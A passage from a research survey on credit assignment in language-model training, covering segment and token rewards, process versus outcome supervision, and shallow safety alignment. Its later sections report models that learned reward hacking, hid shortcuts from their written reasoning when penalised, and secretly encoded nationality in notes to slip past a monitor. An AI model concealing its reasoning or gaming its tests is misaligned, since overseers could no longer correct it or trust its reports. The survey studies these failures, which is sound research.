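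The gains over DPO were small. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, the win rate rose from 29.4% with DPO to 30.3% with the new method for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, and from 25.9% to 27.0% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The 95% confidence intervals extend about two points either way. The comparison also favours the new method, because DPO was trained only on which response was better, while Li and colleagues' method used GPT-4o's scores for every sentence.

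### Learning segment rewards from whole-response preferences

Yin and colleagues used neither marked errors nor an outside judge. They trained a reward model to score segments, using ordinary preferences between whole responses. First they had to decide where a segment ends. For this they used the entropy of the next-token distribution,

$$H_t = -\sum_v \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

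which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as more tokens become plausible. A new segment starts wherever the entropy under the fine-tuned model exceeds 1.75. With natural logarithms, this is the uncertainty of an even choice among about six tokens. The second half of a familiar name is easy to predict from the first, so the name stays in one piece, while the next phrase could begin in many ways.

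The reward model gives each of the $K$ segments a score $r_k$, based on the segment and everything before it. The average of these scores then takes the place of the single score in the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$e(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(e(x,y_c) - e(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the chosen response has segment scores of 1, 3 and 2 and the rejected one has 1 and 0, the averages are 2 and 0.5, and the implied preference for the chosen response is 82%. Scores of 2, 2 and 2 for the chosen response would give the same preference, so the model has to learn from many comparisons which phrases tend to appear in better responses. Yin and colleagues chose the average because the preferred responses in their data had better average quality, thanks to some key phrases that answered the prompt. They warn that other data may need a different rule.

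PPO implementations usually rescale rewards by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. For segments, one mean for all positions causes trouble. Responses often open with a greeting or a polite phrase that says little and earns a low score. Measured against the overall mean, these openings look bad, and training would teach the model to drop them. The researchers therefore let the mean and the standard deviation depend on the segment's relative place in the response, $p = k/K$:

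$$\text{Mean}(p) = w_\mu \log p + b_\mu, \qquad \text{Std}(p) = w_s \log p + b_s$$

They fitted the four constants by regression on 60,000 examples. Finally, they split each segment's rescaled reward evenly among its tokens, so a reward of 1 for a segment of five tokens becomes 0.2 per token.

The main test used Phi3-mini, a Microsoft model from 2024 with 3.8 billion parameters, and the researchers repeated it on two other models. The scores below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. In this benchmark, a GPT-4 model compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with reference answers, and a statistical correction removes the effect of judges' tendency to favour longer answers.

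| Unit that receives a reward | Phi3-mini | Phi3.1-mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 18.89 | 14.93 | 16.31 |
| Whole response | 27.05 | 19.39 | 21.20 |
| Sentence | 25.56 | not tested | not tested |
| Segment | 31.05 | 26.19 | 25.11 |
| Token | 27.82 | 22.48 | 23.84 |

Segment rewards scored highest on all three models. On Phi3-mini, the 0.8-point gap between token rewards and whole-response rewards is too small to mean much, since sampling error with 805 instructions is about one and a half points. On the other two models, token rewards beat whole-response rewards by about three points. For the Llama model, the researchers raised the entropy cutoff to 2.0, which gives longer segments.

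### Why finer is not steadily better

Finer rewards are not always better. Token rewards did not beat segment rewards, and sentence rewards did not beat whole-response rewards. One reason is that a token often has no meaning of its own. Yin and colleagues show two examples in which their token-level reward model gave high scores to scattered fragments of words. In one example, it rewarded parts of repeated sentences, while the segment-level model gave those sentences consistently low scores. An entropy cutoff of 1.5, which cuts the text into shorter segments, also led to weaker results than cutoffs between 1.75 and 2.25.

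Length may not explain the poor result for sentences. The researchers split sentences at commas and colons as well as full stops, so many of the units were clauses and may have been no longer than the entropy-based segments, which averaged 10 to 22 tokens. The position of the cuts may therefore matter more than their number. The ranking also depends on whether scores are corrected for length. Without the correction, sentences scored 32.92 on Phi3-mini, ahead of whole responses at 29.07 and tokens at 26.46, because sentence rewards produced the longest answers.

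A further experiment tested the reward model and the placement of its rewards separately. When the segment-level reward model gave only one score per response, the win rate was 27.15, about the same as with an ordinary reward model. The segment-level model was therefore no better at judging whole responses, and the gain came from giving rewards segment by segment. In the reverse combination, where an ordinary whole-response reward model scored each segment, the win rate fell to 14.39, below the untrained model's 18.89, and answers shrank to less than half their previous length. If the ordinary model gives low scores to text that breaks off early, as Yuan, Yue and colleagues found, each additional segment adds another low score, and the best strategy is to stop soon.

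The details of the rescaling made more difference than the choice of unit. With segment rewards but one overall mean and standard deviation, Phi3-mini scored 17.34, and with no rescaling it scored 19.64. Both are close to the score before training, so a researcher who tried segment rewards with the standard settings could easily have concluded that they do not work. How the reward was spread within a segment also mattered. Giving the full segment reward to each token, which makes long segments count for more, reduced the win rate to 26.34 and produced short answers. Leaving the whole reward at the end of the segment gave 25.98 and long answers, though on Arena-Hard it beat the even split by 39.1 to 34.0.

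### S2T-RLHF: sentences first, then tokens

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *S2T-RLHF* that a preference about a whole response is a noisy signal, and that dividing it into hundreds of token rewards adds detail the preference never contained. Training can then follow the reward model's local quirks. They propose dividing the score among sentences first, then allowing only limited differences between the tokens in each sentence.

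To find out how much a sentence matters, they delete one word from it, up to three times with different words, and record how the reward model's score and the sentence's embedding change. (An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text.) A regression turns these changes into an influence vector $v_i$ for each sentence. The shares come from a bargaining rule. Let $M_{ij} = \langle v_i, v_j\rangle$ measure how far two sentences influence the score in the same way, and find positive numbers $b_i$ such that

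$$u_i = \sum_j M_{ij}\, b_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad u_i\, b_i = 1 \quad \text{for every } i$$

Sentence $i$ then receives the fraction $u_i / \sum_j u_j$ of the score. If two sentences affect the score in unrelated ways, one twice as strongly as the other, their shares are two thirds and one third. A small network, trained along with the language model, divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

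In practice these shares only adjust the usual advantage $A$. With $w_t$ for a token's share and $\bar w$ for the average share,

$$A_t = A\,\big[(1-m) + m\,\text{clip}(w_t/\bar w)\big]$$

where the clipping stops any token from getting too much or too little. All the shares are positive, so every token keeps the sign of the whole response's advantage. A bad sentence in a good response still gets a push upwards, only a weaker one if its share is small. The segment rewards of Yin and colleagues, by contrast, can be negative in a response that is good overall.

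Chen and colleagues compared their method with ordinary PPO, ABC and SCAR, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With a Qwen3 model of 4 billion parameters, their method won 56.8% of comparisons against PPO and lost 29.8%. The margin was smaller against ABC (50.9% to 31.5%) and smaller still against SCAR (46.3% to 35.6%). Each training step took 82% longer than with PPO, compared with 131% longer for SCAR. Most of the extra time in their method came from additional calls to the reward model.

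Most of the method's advantage over PPO remains without any estimate of which sentences matter. A variant that gave each sentence in a response an equal share of the reward, but was otherwise the same, still beat PPO by 51.4% to 38.8%, compared with 53.3% to 38.3% for the full method.

The evidence for their main claim, which is about stability, is mixed. Early in training, the PPO objective changed from step to step by an average of 0.0010 with the full method and 0.0113 with ordinary PPO. Late in training, the figures were 0.0072 and 0.0111, a much smaller difference, and the reported spreads are larger than the averages. In an illustrative run with a high learning rate, rewards drifted below zero with ABC and SCAR but not with the new method.

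### Direction-aware credit from reward-model gradients

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, assign credit to single tokens and report some of the largest gains. They start from GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same advantage $A$, and ask which of the resulting token updates would raise the reward model's score.

The gradient of the score with respect to a token's embedding shows how the score would change if the embedding moved slightly. Following this slope to the embedding of any other token gives a rough estimate of the score had the model written that token instead. Let $C_t(v)$ be the estimate for token $v$, minus the average over all tokens weighted by their current probabilities $p_t$, in units of the standard deviation of scores in the group. The credit of the token that the model actually wrote is

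$$d_t = p_t(y_t)\,C_t(y_t) - \sum_v p_t(v)^2\, C_t(v)$$

Suppose there are two candidates, and the estimate for the written token is 2 units higher. If each has probability 0.5, the values of $C_t$ are +1 and −1 and the credit is 0.5. If the written token has probability 0.9, the values are +0.2 and −1.8 and the credit is 0.036. The credit therefore depends on how much room the model has to change, unlike a plain estimate of the token's importance.

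Each token's advantage is then multiplied by a weight:

$$\tilde A_t = A\,w_t, \qquad w_t = T\,\frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} e^{A d_s/\tau}}$$

The weights average one, and the temperature $\tau$ keeps them from becoming too unequal, with a limit of 4 in the main experiments. Training pushes up most strongly on the highest-credit tokens in a good response, and pushes down most strongly on the lowest-credit tokens in a bad one. In one bad response, which identified a search engine from insufficient clues, the word "Google" received a high weight. As in S2T-RLHF, no weight is negative, so the weights never change the sign of the advantage.

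On AlpacaEval, without a length correction, the win rate of Qwen3-14B-Base rose from 37.4% with GRPO to 49.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 9.7% to 12.6% starting from the base model with light fine-tuning, and from 21.6% to 27.1% starting from the instruction-tuned version. The instruction-tuned Qwen model gained less than a point, which is within the spread of three runs. Training took 6% to 9% more GPU time. The reward model and the language model must share a vocabulary.

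The most convincing test shuffled the weights within each response, which kept the same weights but assigned them to the wrong tokens. The Qwen base model's win rate dropped to 32.6%, below plain GRPO, so the gain depended on finding the right tokens. Other token-level methods did not achieve the same gain in this setting. RED reached 13.2%, and P2T, which uses reward-model gradients but ignores the direction of the update, reached 36.4%.

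These results suggest that single tokens are not always too small a unit. Like Chen and colleagues, Hu and colleagues limited how far the weights could differ from one another, which may be why the noise did less damage. But Hu and colleagues did not compare their method with sentence or segment rewards, and the methods can't be ranked across studies that used different models, algorithms and judges.

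### What these studies measure

Most of the evidence concerns the helpfulness of fairly short chat answers. In the experiments of Yin and colleagues, Phi3-mini's answers on Arena-Hard averaged about 600 tokens, and training capped responses at 1,024. Li and colleagues did compare their models for safety, but on general instructions, and found little difference between methods. (Rewards for steps in mathematical reasoning have their own literature.)

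Chen and colleagues come closer to testing safety. They gave their trained model harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark and had a larger reward model compare its responses with those of the other methods. S2T-RLHF beat PPO by 52.5% to 43.4% but lost to SCAR by 49.6% to 44.4%. A preference between two whole responses does not show whether either model refused, or whether a refusal would have held 200 tokens into the response. None of these comparisons measures safety position by position, so they do not show whether finer credit assignment would make alignment less shallow.

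Some safety studies look beyond the opening of a response, but they change something other than how finely a preference reward is assigned. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changes the order of the training examples and measures how much less likely each token of a given unsafe response becomes after alignment. Between positions 20 and 100, the average drop in log-probability was 3.3 with the baseline and 9.0 with the curriculum. This means that a typical token in that range became about 27 times less likely than under the unaligned model with the baseline, and about 8,000 times less likely with the curriculum. The measure does not show what the model would write instead.

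*SafeSteer* (2026) trains a model on a set of safety-related tokens that depends on how much of the response the method examines. It picks words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", when it examines only the first token, and words that give reasons for refusing, such as "illegal" and "harmful", when it examines longer responses. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a sentence-level judge to give a higher reward the earlier the model's reasoning recognises a harmful request.

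The most direct attempts to place a safety signal later in the response use diffusion language models, which start from a masked response and fill in its positions over several passes. *Where to Start Alignment?* (2025) rewards such a model for producing refusal sentences at tokens 20 to 60, so that a harmful response breaks off even if an attacker controls its opening. *A2D* (2025) masks random positions in harmful responses and trains the model to put an end marker there. Because these models can fill a late position before an early one, neither result carries over directly to models that write one token after another.

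## Rewards for steps and rewards for outcomes

In mathematics and programming, developers often attach rewards to steps, where a step is usually one line of working. Suppose a model has to say how full a 64-litre tank is when it holds 16 litres, and writes:

1. The tank is 16/64 full.
2. The digit 6 appears above and below the line, so it cancels, which leaves 1/4.
3. The tank is a quarter full.

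The answer is right, but the second step is nonsense. Cancelling digits happens to work for 16/64, but for 26/64 it would give 2/4, which is wrong. An outcome reward checks only the answer, so this solution scores 1. Under GRPO, if some of the model's other attempts fail, training makes the bad step more likely along with the good ones. A process reward scores each step, so it would give 1, 0 and 1, or 1, 0 and 0 if a step counts as correct only when all the steps before it are correct too.

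The same distinction applies to reward models. An outcome reward model learns from labels for final answers, and a process reward model learns from labels for steps. Ranking finished solutions with a process reward model requires combining its step scores into one number. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies the estimated probabilities that each step is correct. If the steps in the tank solution get 0.98, 0.10 and 0.90, the solution scores 0.09, even though its answer is right. Multiplying also penalises long solutions, since twenty steps at 0.98 each score only 0.67.

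### The first experiments

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. A major mistake was a false statement, or a step the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. After every step, the process reward model predicted whether the steps so far were correct, and the outcome reward model predicted whether the final answer would be right.

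The researchers measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of right answers reached with at least one wrong step, as in the tank example. In the table, "outcome training" means the model started from a prompt with five worked examples, then trained only on its own solutions that reached the right answer. "Imitation" means supervised fine-tuning on human solutions, which counts as process supervision because it covers every step. For each problem, the researchers sampled 96 solutions and selected one by the method in the second column.

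| Training | Selection | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome training | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome training | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then training on the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
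| Imitation, then training on the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Process supervision made little difference to final answers but a large difference to the working. The small gaps between the last four trace error rates are not meaningful, because annotators disagreed so often. The 3.5% rate would be 0.5% if a solution counted as wrong only when both raters found a mistake, and 6.5% if one rater was enough.

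Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome reward model's predictions, surprisingly, agreed more closely with the step labels than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. When they used it to train a model given human working only in its prompt's five examples, trace error was 5.5%, compared with 12.4% when they trained on final answers directly. A plausible reason is that bad working seldom leads to the right answer in problems like these, so spotting bad steps is the easiest way to predict a wrong answer. The researchers warn that the effect may be specific to this dataset.

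Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder competition problems and about 800,000 step labels. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a person checked each step of the training solutions, and the process reward model learned to predict those judgements. Choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the process reward model picked a correct one for 78.2% of problems and the outcome reward model for 72.4%. Process supervision did improve final answers here, perhaps because the problems were harder and there were more labels. But the reward models only chose among solutions written by another model, which was never trained against them and so had no chance to learn what they get wrong.

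### Step labels without annotators

Having people check mathematics is slow and expensive, so researchers soon looked for automatic labels. Math-Shepherd, a method from 2023, stops a solution after a step, has a model finish it several times and counts how often the answer is right. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) uses the resulting fractions as training targets, where human labels would be 0 or 1. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step gets 0.75. An estimate from eight continuations is rough. If the true chance of success is one half, the standard error is about 0.18. More continuations give a better estimate but require more computation.

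Another problem, which more computation cannot solve, is that these labels measure how likely the model is to reach the right answer after a step, not whether the step is correct. After the bogus cancellation, the model has 1/4 on the page and will almost always give the right answer, so the bad step gets a label near 1, but a valid step that leads into difficult algebra gets a low label. If the model often notices and corrects its own mistakes, those mistakes will also get high labels.

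*AutoPSV* (2024) avoids continuations by training a verifier on final answers and reading its score partway through a solution. A well-trained verifier's score estimates the chance of a right final answer, so a sharp drop suggests a mistake. If the score falls from 0.8 to 0.3 after a step, the relative change is −62.5%. The method treats the first drop beyond a threshold as the first error. This takes much less computation, but it too would miss the error in the tank solution, because the chance of a right answer does not fall there.

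A third approach uses the log-ratios familiar from DPO. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a language model on outcome labels so that its log-ratio to a reference model, added up over the response, predicts whether the answer is right. The reward for step $k$ is then the part of the sum that belongs to that step:

$$r_k = \beta \sum_{t \in \text{step } k} \rho_t$$

Here $\rho_t$ is this model's log-ratio at token $t$, and the constant $\beta$ sets the scale of the rewards.

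The training data were 33,000 problems with eight solutions each, and the test was to choose the best of several solutions. Adding step-level labels brought no further improvement. The rewards may still fall on the wrong steps, because outcome labels constrain only the total reward and not how it is divided among the steps. The same is true of DPO and of segment rewards learned from preferences.

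PRIME (2025) turns this into a training method. As Wang and colleagues describe it, PRIME keeps updating the implicit reward model on outcome labels for the responses sampled during training, and adds its process rewards to the ordinary outcome reward. The outcome part of a response's credit is its score minus the average score of the others in its group. If one of four responses is right, it gets 1 − 0 = 1, and each wrong one gets 0 − 1/3 = −0.33. The process part then varies the credit from token to token. PRIME needs outcomes that are either right or wrong. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) removes this restriction by learning the log-ratios from preferences between whole sequences of actions, in the manner of DPO.

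### Are outcome rewards harder to learn from?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether step rewards give a real statistical advantage. In their setting, a solution has $H$ steps. Each step has a true reward $r^*(s,a)$ that depends only on the current state $s$ and the action $a$, and the outcome $R$ is the sum of these rewards. With process supervision the learner sees every term, and with outcome supervision only the sum. Their method finds the step rewards whose sums best fit the observed outcomes,

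$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \sum_{\text{solutions}} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) - R\Big)^2$$

and then uses them as if people had supplied them. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average total reward of a model $\pi$, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the same average under the estimated rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(N/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of solutions in the data, $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions and the sign $\lesssim$ hides a constant. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often $\pi$ reaches them and how often the model that produced the data did. The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the solutions are independent samples from one model.

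This is surprising because errors could cancel. An estimate might be 0.3 too high at an early step and 0.3 too low at a later one, and the sums would still fit. But many beginnings can lead to the same state, and many endings can follow it. The estimate has to fit nearly all the combinations, so its error on the beginning must be nearly the same whichever beginning led to the state. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision, apart from factors polynomial in $H$, and that any gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms. Those factors are not always small, since the number of solutions the bound requires to guarantee a given accuracy grows with the cube of $H$.

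In their discussion of DPO, the researchers acknowledge a limitation for language models. If each token is an action, the state is the entire text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to it, so coverage of states becomes coverage of whole responses. If a model makes each token of a 100-token response 10% more likely than the model that produced the data did, the ratio of their probabilities for the whole response is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. The usual guarantees for process supervision depend on the same coverage, so the comparison between process and outcome supervision still holds, but only because both guarantees become very weak.

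For alignment, the assumption that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards matters more. The tank solution has an outcome of 1 whether or not its second step is valid. If people care about valid steps for their own sake, the outcome doesn't measure everything they want, and collecting more outcome data won't change that.

Their second result concerns step rewards from sampled continuations. A step's advantage, the change it causes in the expected outcome, is a safe reward. Over a whole solution, the advantages add up on average to the outcome minus a starting value, so the best model under these rewards is also the best under the outcome, whichever model writes the continuations. The researchers prove that rewarding the Q-value, which is the expected outcome after the step, can favour worse behaviour. This could happen, for example, when solutions vary in length. If the chance of success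 is already 1, another empty step adds 1 to the total under Q-values and 0 under advantages.

### Outcome rewards in DeepSeek-R1 and later combinations

DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning mainly by rewarding outcomes that a program could check, and also rewarded use of the required format. Its 2025 report gives three reasons for rejecting process reward models. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, because automatic labels were not good enough and human labels do not scale. Third, a learned step reward invites reward hacking, in which a model scores well in ways its designers did not want. DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs.

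*VeriGate* (2026) addresses the third reason. It argues that process reward models improve credit assignment, but warns that a model trained directly on their scores can exploit their flaws without reasoning any better. It therefore uses a verifier to gate step-level supervision in GRPO. PURE, which Wang and colleagues also cover, changes how the step scores combine. Normally each step gets credit for the sum of the scores from that point on, so one undeserved high score raises the credit of every earlier step. In PURE, all steps up to and including the worst one get the worst step's score, and later steps get nothing. With scores of 0.98, 0.10 and 0.90, the first step's credit is 1.98 under the sum and 0.10 under PURE. Padding the solution with a fourth step that scores 0.9 would raise the first step's credit under the sum but not under PURE.

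Other work replaces the learned judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that process reward models bring back the reliance on a learned judge that checking outcomes had removed. It instead uses a program to check each step against the declared types of the operation the step uses. Such a check is reliable for errors of form but may miss errors of content. For example, cancelling matching digits is not a valid way to simplify a fraction, but a type check alone would pass it because it takes a fraction and returns a fraction.

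*LeanPRM* (2026) gets its step labels from the proof checker Lean, which tests content, and uses them to train a verifier for ordinary mathematical prose. These labels are much better grounded than labels from a language model, but the verifier is still a learned model, and optimising against it could expose its mistakes.

### Penalising what the reasoning admits

When the steps are a model's written reasoning, a step reward can teach the model to reason well or only to write text that looks good to the judge. Suppose passing the tests earns 1, a shortcut always passes, an honest attempt passes 40% of the time, and the judge subtracts 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. An honest attempt earns 0.4 on average, a shortcut mentioned in the reasoning earns 0.5, and an unmentioned shortcut earns 1. A penalty above 0.6 would make the honest attempt score higher than the mentioned shortcut,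 but the unmentioned shortcut would still earn 1.

Something like this happened at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61%, while features of the solutions that go with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run.

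These percentages measure different things, but a rough calculation connects them. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the features of the solutions, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop would then come from the model writing less about shortcuts, and very little from it taking fewer open ones.

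A comparison run in which Google hid the reasoning supports this reading. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout that run, so the penalty was probably what suppressed them. It is less clear that the penalty caused the 26% rise, since models can learn more shortcuts during training anyway. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

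OpenAI had reported the same danger in 2025, finding that models can learn to hide their intentions and keep misbehaving when their reasoning is directly and strongly supervised. In those experiments, though, light pressure produced agents that were more capable and better aligned, possibly because a model sometimes needs to write out its reasoning to work out a shortcut. Penalizing that reasoning would then prevent some shortcuts before the model learns to work them out without writing.

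OpenAI later found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant, but its tests showed no clear loss in how well monitors could read that reasoning. It could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The effect of grading reasoning probably depends on both how strong the pressure is and what exactly it penalises.

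Some researchers grade reasoning on purpose. The reward for early recognition of harmful requests in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* could teach just that, or only early sentences that sound like it. (Whether thinking changes a refusal is a separate matter.)

### Approving steps without rewarding their results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, make a case for judging steps, provided that a step earns nothing from what happens later. They are concerned with multi-step reward hacking, where at least two steps are jointly necessary for the undeserved reward and neither is enough alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it chooses each action for its own reward plus all later ones:

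$$\max_{a_i}\; r_i + \mathbb{E}\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j$$

where the discount $\gamma$ is at most 1. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, drops the later rewards and adds an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be:

$$\max_{a_i}\; r^I_i + r^A_i$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the approval. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to work. The researchers prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control future states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by persuading a human rater that a bad step is good.

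In the first MONA experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The first step earned a reward for valid and correct tests, and the second for code that met the requirements of those tests. Rewarding both steps was already ordinary process supervision. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model still learned to write correct tests that all had the same output, which made the second step trivial. The measured reward was high, but the code did badly on good tests that the model had not seen. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was much better. This pattern held on average over ten runs of each method.

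A second experiment is closer to Google's case. A model reviewed loan applications in which the applicant's nationality helped predict how the loan would perform, and a monitor checked the model's notes for references to nationality. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to secretly encode nationality in its notes and use it in the final decision. MONA prevented this because it did not reward the notes for their effect on the decision. A penalty on the notes is much less likely to teach concealment if the model gains nothing later from hiding information in them.

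Farquhar and colleagues require that approval not depend on how the action turned out. They found that when it does, multi-step hacking can return even with short-sighted optimisation. This requirement excludes step labels derived from sampled continuations but allows human judgements of steps. Uesato and colleagues had already done something similar in 2022. When they trained on the process reward model, they treated each step as a separate episode and kept the highest-scoring candidate.

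MONA does not prevent single-step hacking, such as telling users what they want to hear, and a model may also pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. MONA may also reduce performance, because a model trained this way will not learn good strategies that its overseers fail to recognise. For that reason, the researchers do not recommend it for today's systems, where they consider the risks limited.

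The MONA paper defines a step as ending with a reward or a response from the environment. If a reasoning model thinks for thousands of tokens and gets one reward for its answer, the thinking and the answer together are a single step, and MONA doesn't change the incentives within it. Developers could split the reasoning into smaller steps and stop the reward for the answer from reaching them, but R1 learned which reasoning works from that reward.

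## Where trained models differ from base models, position by position

Qi and colleagues based their finding of shallow safety alignment on two base models, Llama-2-7B (2023) and Gemma-7B (2024), and the chat models their developers made from them. They compared the models on 330 harmful answers written by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without its safeguards. In both pairs, the per-token KL divergence between the chat and base models was much higher at the first few tokens than later. After a short stretch of harmful text, the chat model's next-token probabilities largely matched the base model's.

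The chat models' refusals also nearly always began the same way. On the same requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma chat model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. To test the effect of these words alone, the researchers had the base models complete answers that started with the opening of a refusal. GPT-4 judged which of the answers were harmful.

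| Opening given to the base model | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without any added words, the chat models gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the requests. So by this measure, five words made a model with no safety training about as safe as a fully trained one. The base model has learned from ordinary text that people who start to refuse usually go on refusing. An apology alone has less effect, probably because almost anything can follow one.

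Safety training could therefore do well on an ordinary test by changing only the opening. The refusal phrases show that this shortcut exists, and the divergence profile is evidence that the two chat models had taken it. (Whether such models carry on when someone else starts a harmful answer for them is a separate experiment.)

*A2D* reports a similar pattern in two diffusion language models, which can fill in the positions of a response in different orders. Divergence from the base model was high in the earliest steps of writing and then fell quickly, whichever rule was used to choose the next position. The divergence therefore seems to be concentrated in the positions written first rather than those that come first in the text.

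### Style and substance in ordinary answers

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had already found the same pattern in answers to ordinary instructions, not just refusals. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat answer 1,000 instructions, choosing its most likely token at each position, and checked how the base model ranked that token after the same text. The chat model's token ranked first in the base model at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. Two other pairs of models gave similar results, although their developers had used only supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning.

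The tokens that the base model ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or part of refusals and warnings, such as "cannot" and "sorry". The facts generally came from the base model. In one answer about a dog breed, its first choices included "Chihuahua" and most of the details about the dog's weight and length. The two models also diverged less later in the response. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's choice ranked on average among the base model's top five, and by the end of a response the base model gave it a probability close to 1.

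This agreement depends on the chat model having written everything up to that point. In a 100-token answer, the base model's top choice would still differ about 22 times, and any of those differences could lead to a different answer. The experiment does show that the base model can follow an assistant's answer once it is under way. Lin and colleagues took this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that models acquire nearly all their knowledge before alignment and that alignment mainly teaches them a style of response. They also found that a base model with a good system prompt and three example answers could match or beat a fine-tuned version of the same model.

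Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, measured how far a superficial change can go. They froze all the layers of a base model except the last, a matrix $W$ that turns the model's internal state $h_t$ into a raw score for every token. Then they trained only a correction $\Delta W$ to this matrix, so that the scores

$$z_t = (W + \Delta W)\,h_t$$

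gave next-token probabilities as close as possible to those of the chat model. The correction can make some words more likely and others less so, given what the base model has already worked out. But it can't change how the model combines information from earlier tokens. The results for Llama-2-7B were:

| Test | Base model | Base model with corrected output layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
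| Harmful answers (AdvBench) | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Truthful and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Correct answers to word problems (GSM8K) | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |

The corrected output layer was enough for safety. For truthfulness, it was nearly enough in this model but recovered only two thirds of the gain in the 13-billion-parameter version. In mathematics, it recovered a little over half of the gain. Each model began its own responses on AdvBench, so the result there shows that a very simple change can produce refusals, but not whether the modified model would refuse after a harmful opening.

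The researchers also compared the models position by position on 100 test examples. The base and chat models differed most in about the first ten tokens, where the corrected output layer brought the divergence close to zero. The divergence that remained at later positions was harder to remove.

One of their examples shows why that remainder matters. A customer buys pastries for \$204, \$160 and \$330. The chat model correctly gives the total as \$694. The base model with the corrected output layer sets out the same steps just as tidily but gives the total as \$894, so the important difference is a single digit near the end. Average divergence late in a response can therefore be low even when a few late tokens decide whether the answer is right.

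### Preference data cut short

Early changes may occur because the training data reward them. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a preference a reward model can learn from the beginning of each response. They cut both responses in every training pair to a fixed share of their length, trained reward models on the shortened responses, and tested the models on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known preferences, where guessing would score 50%.

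| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
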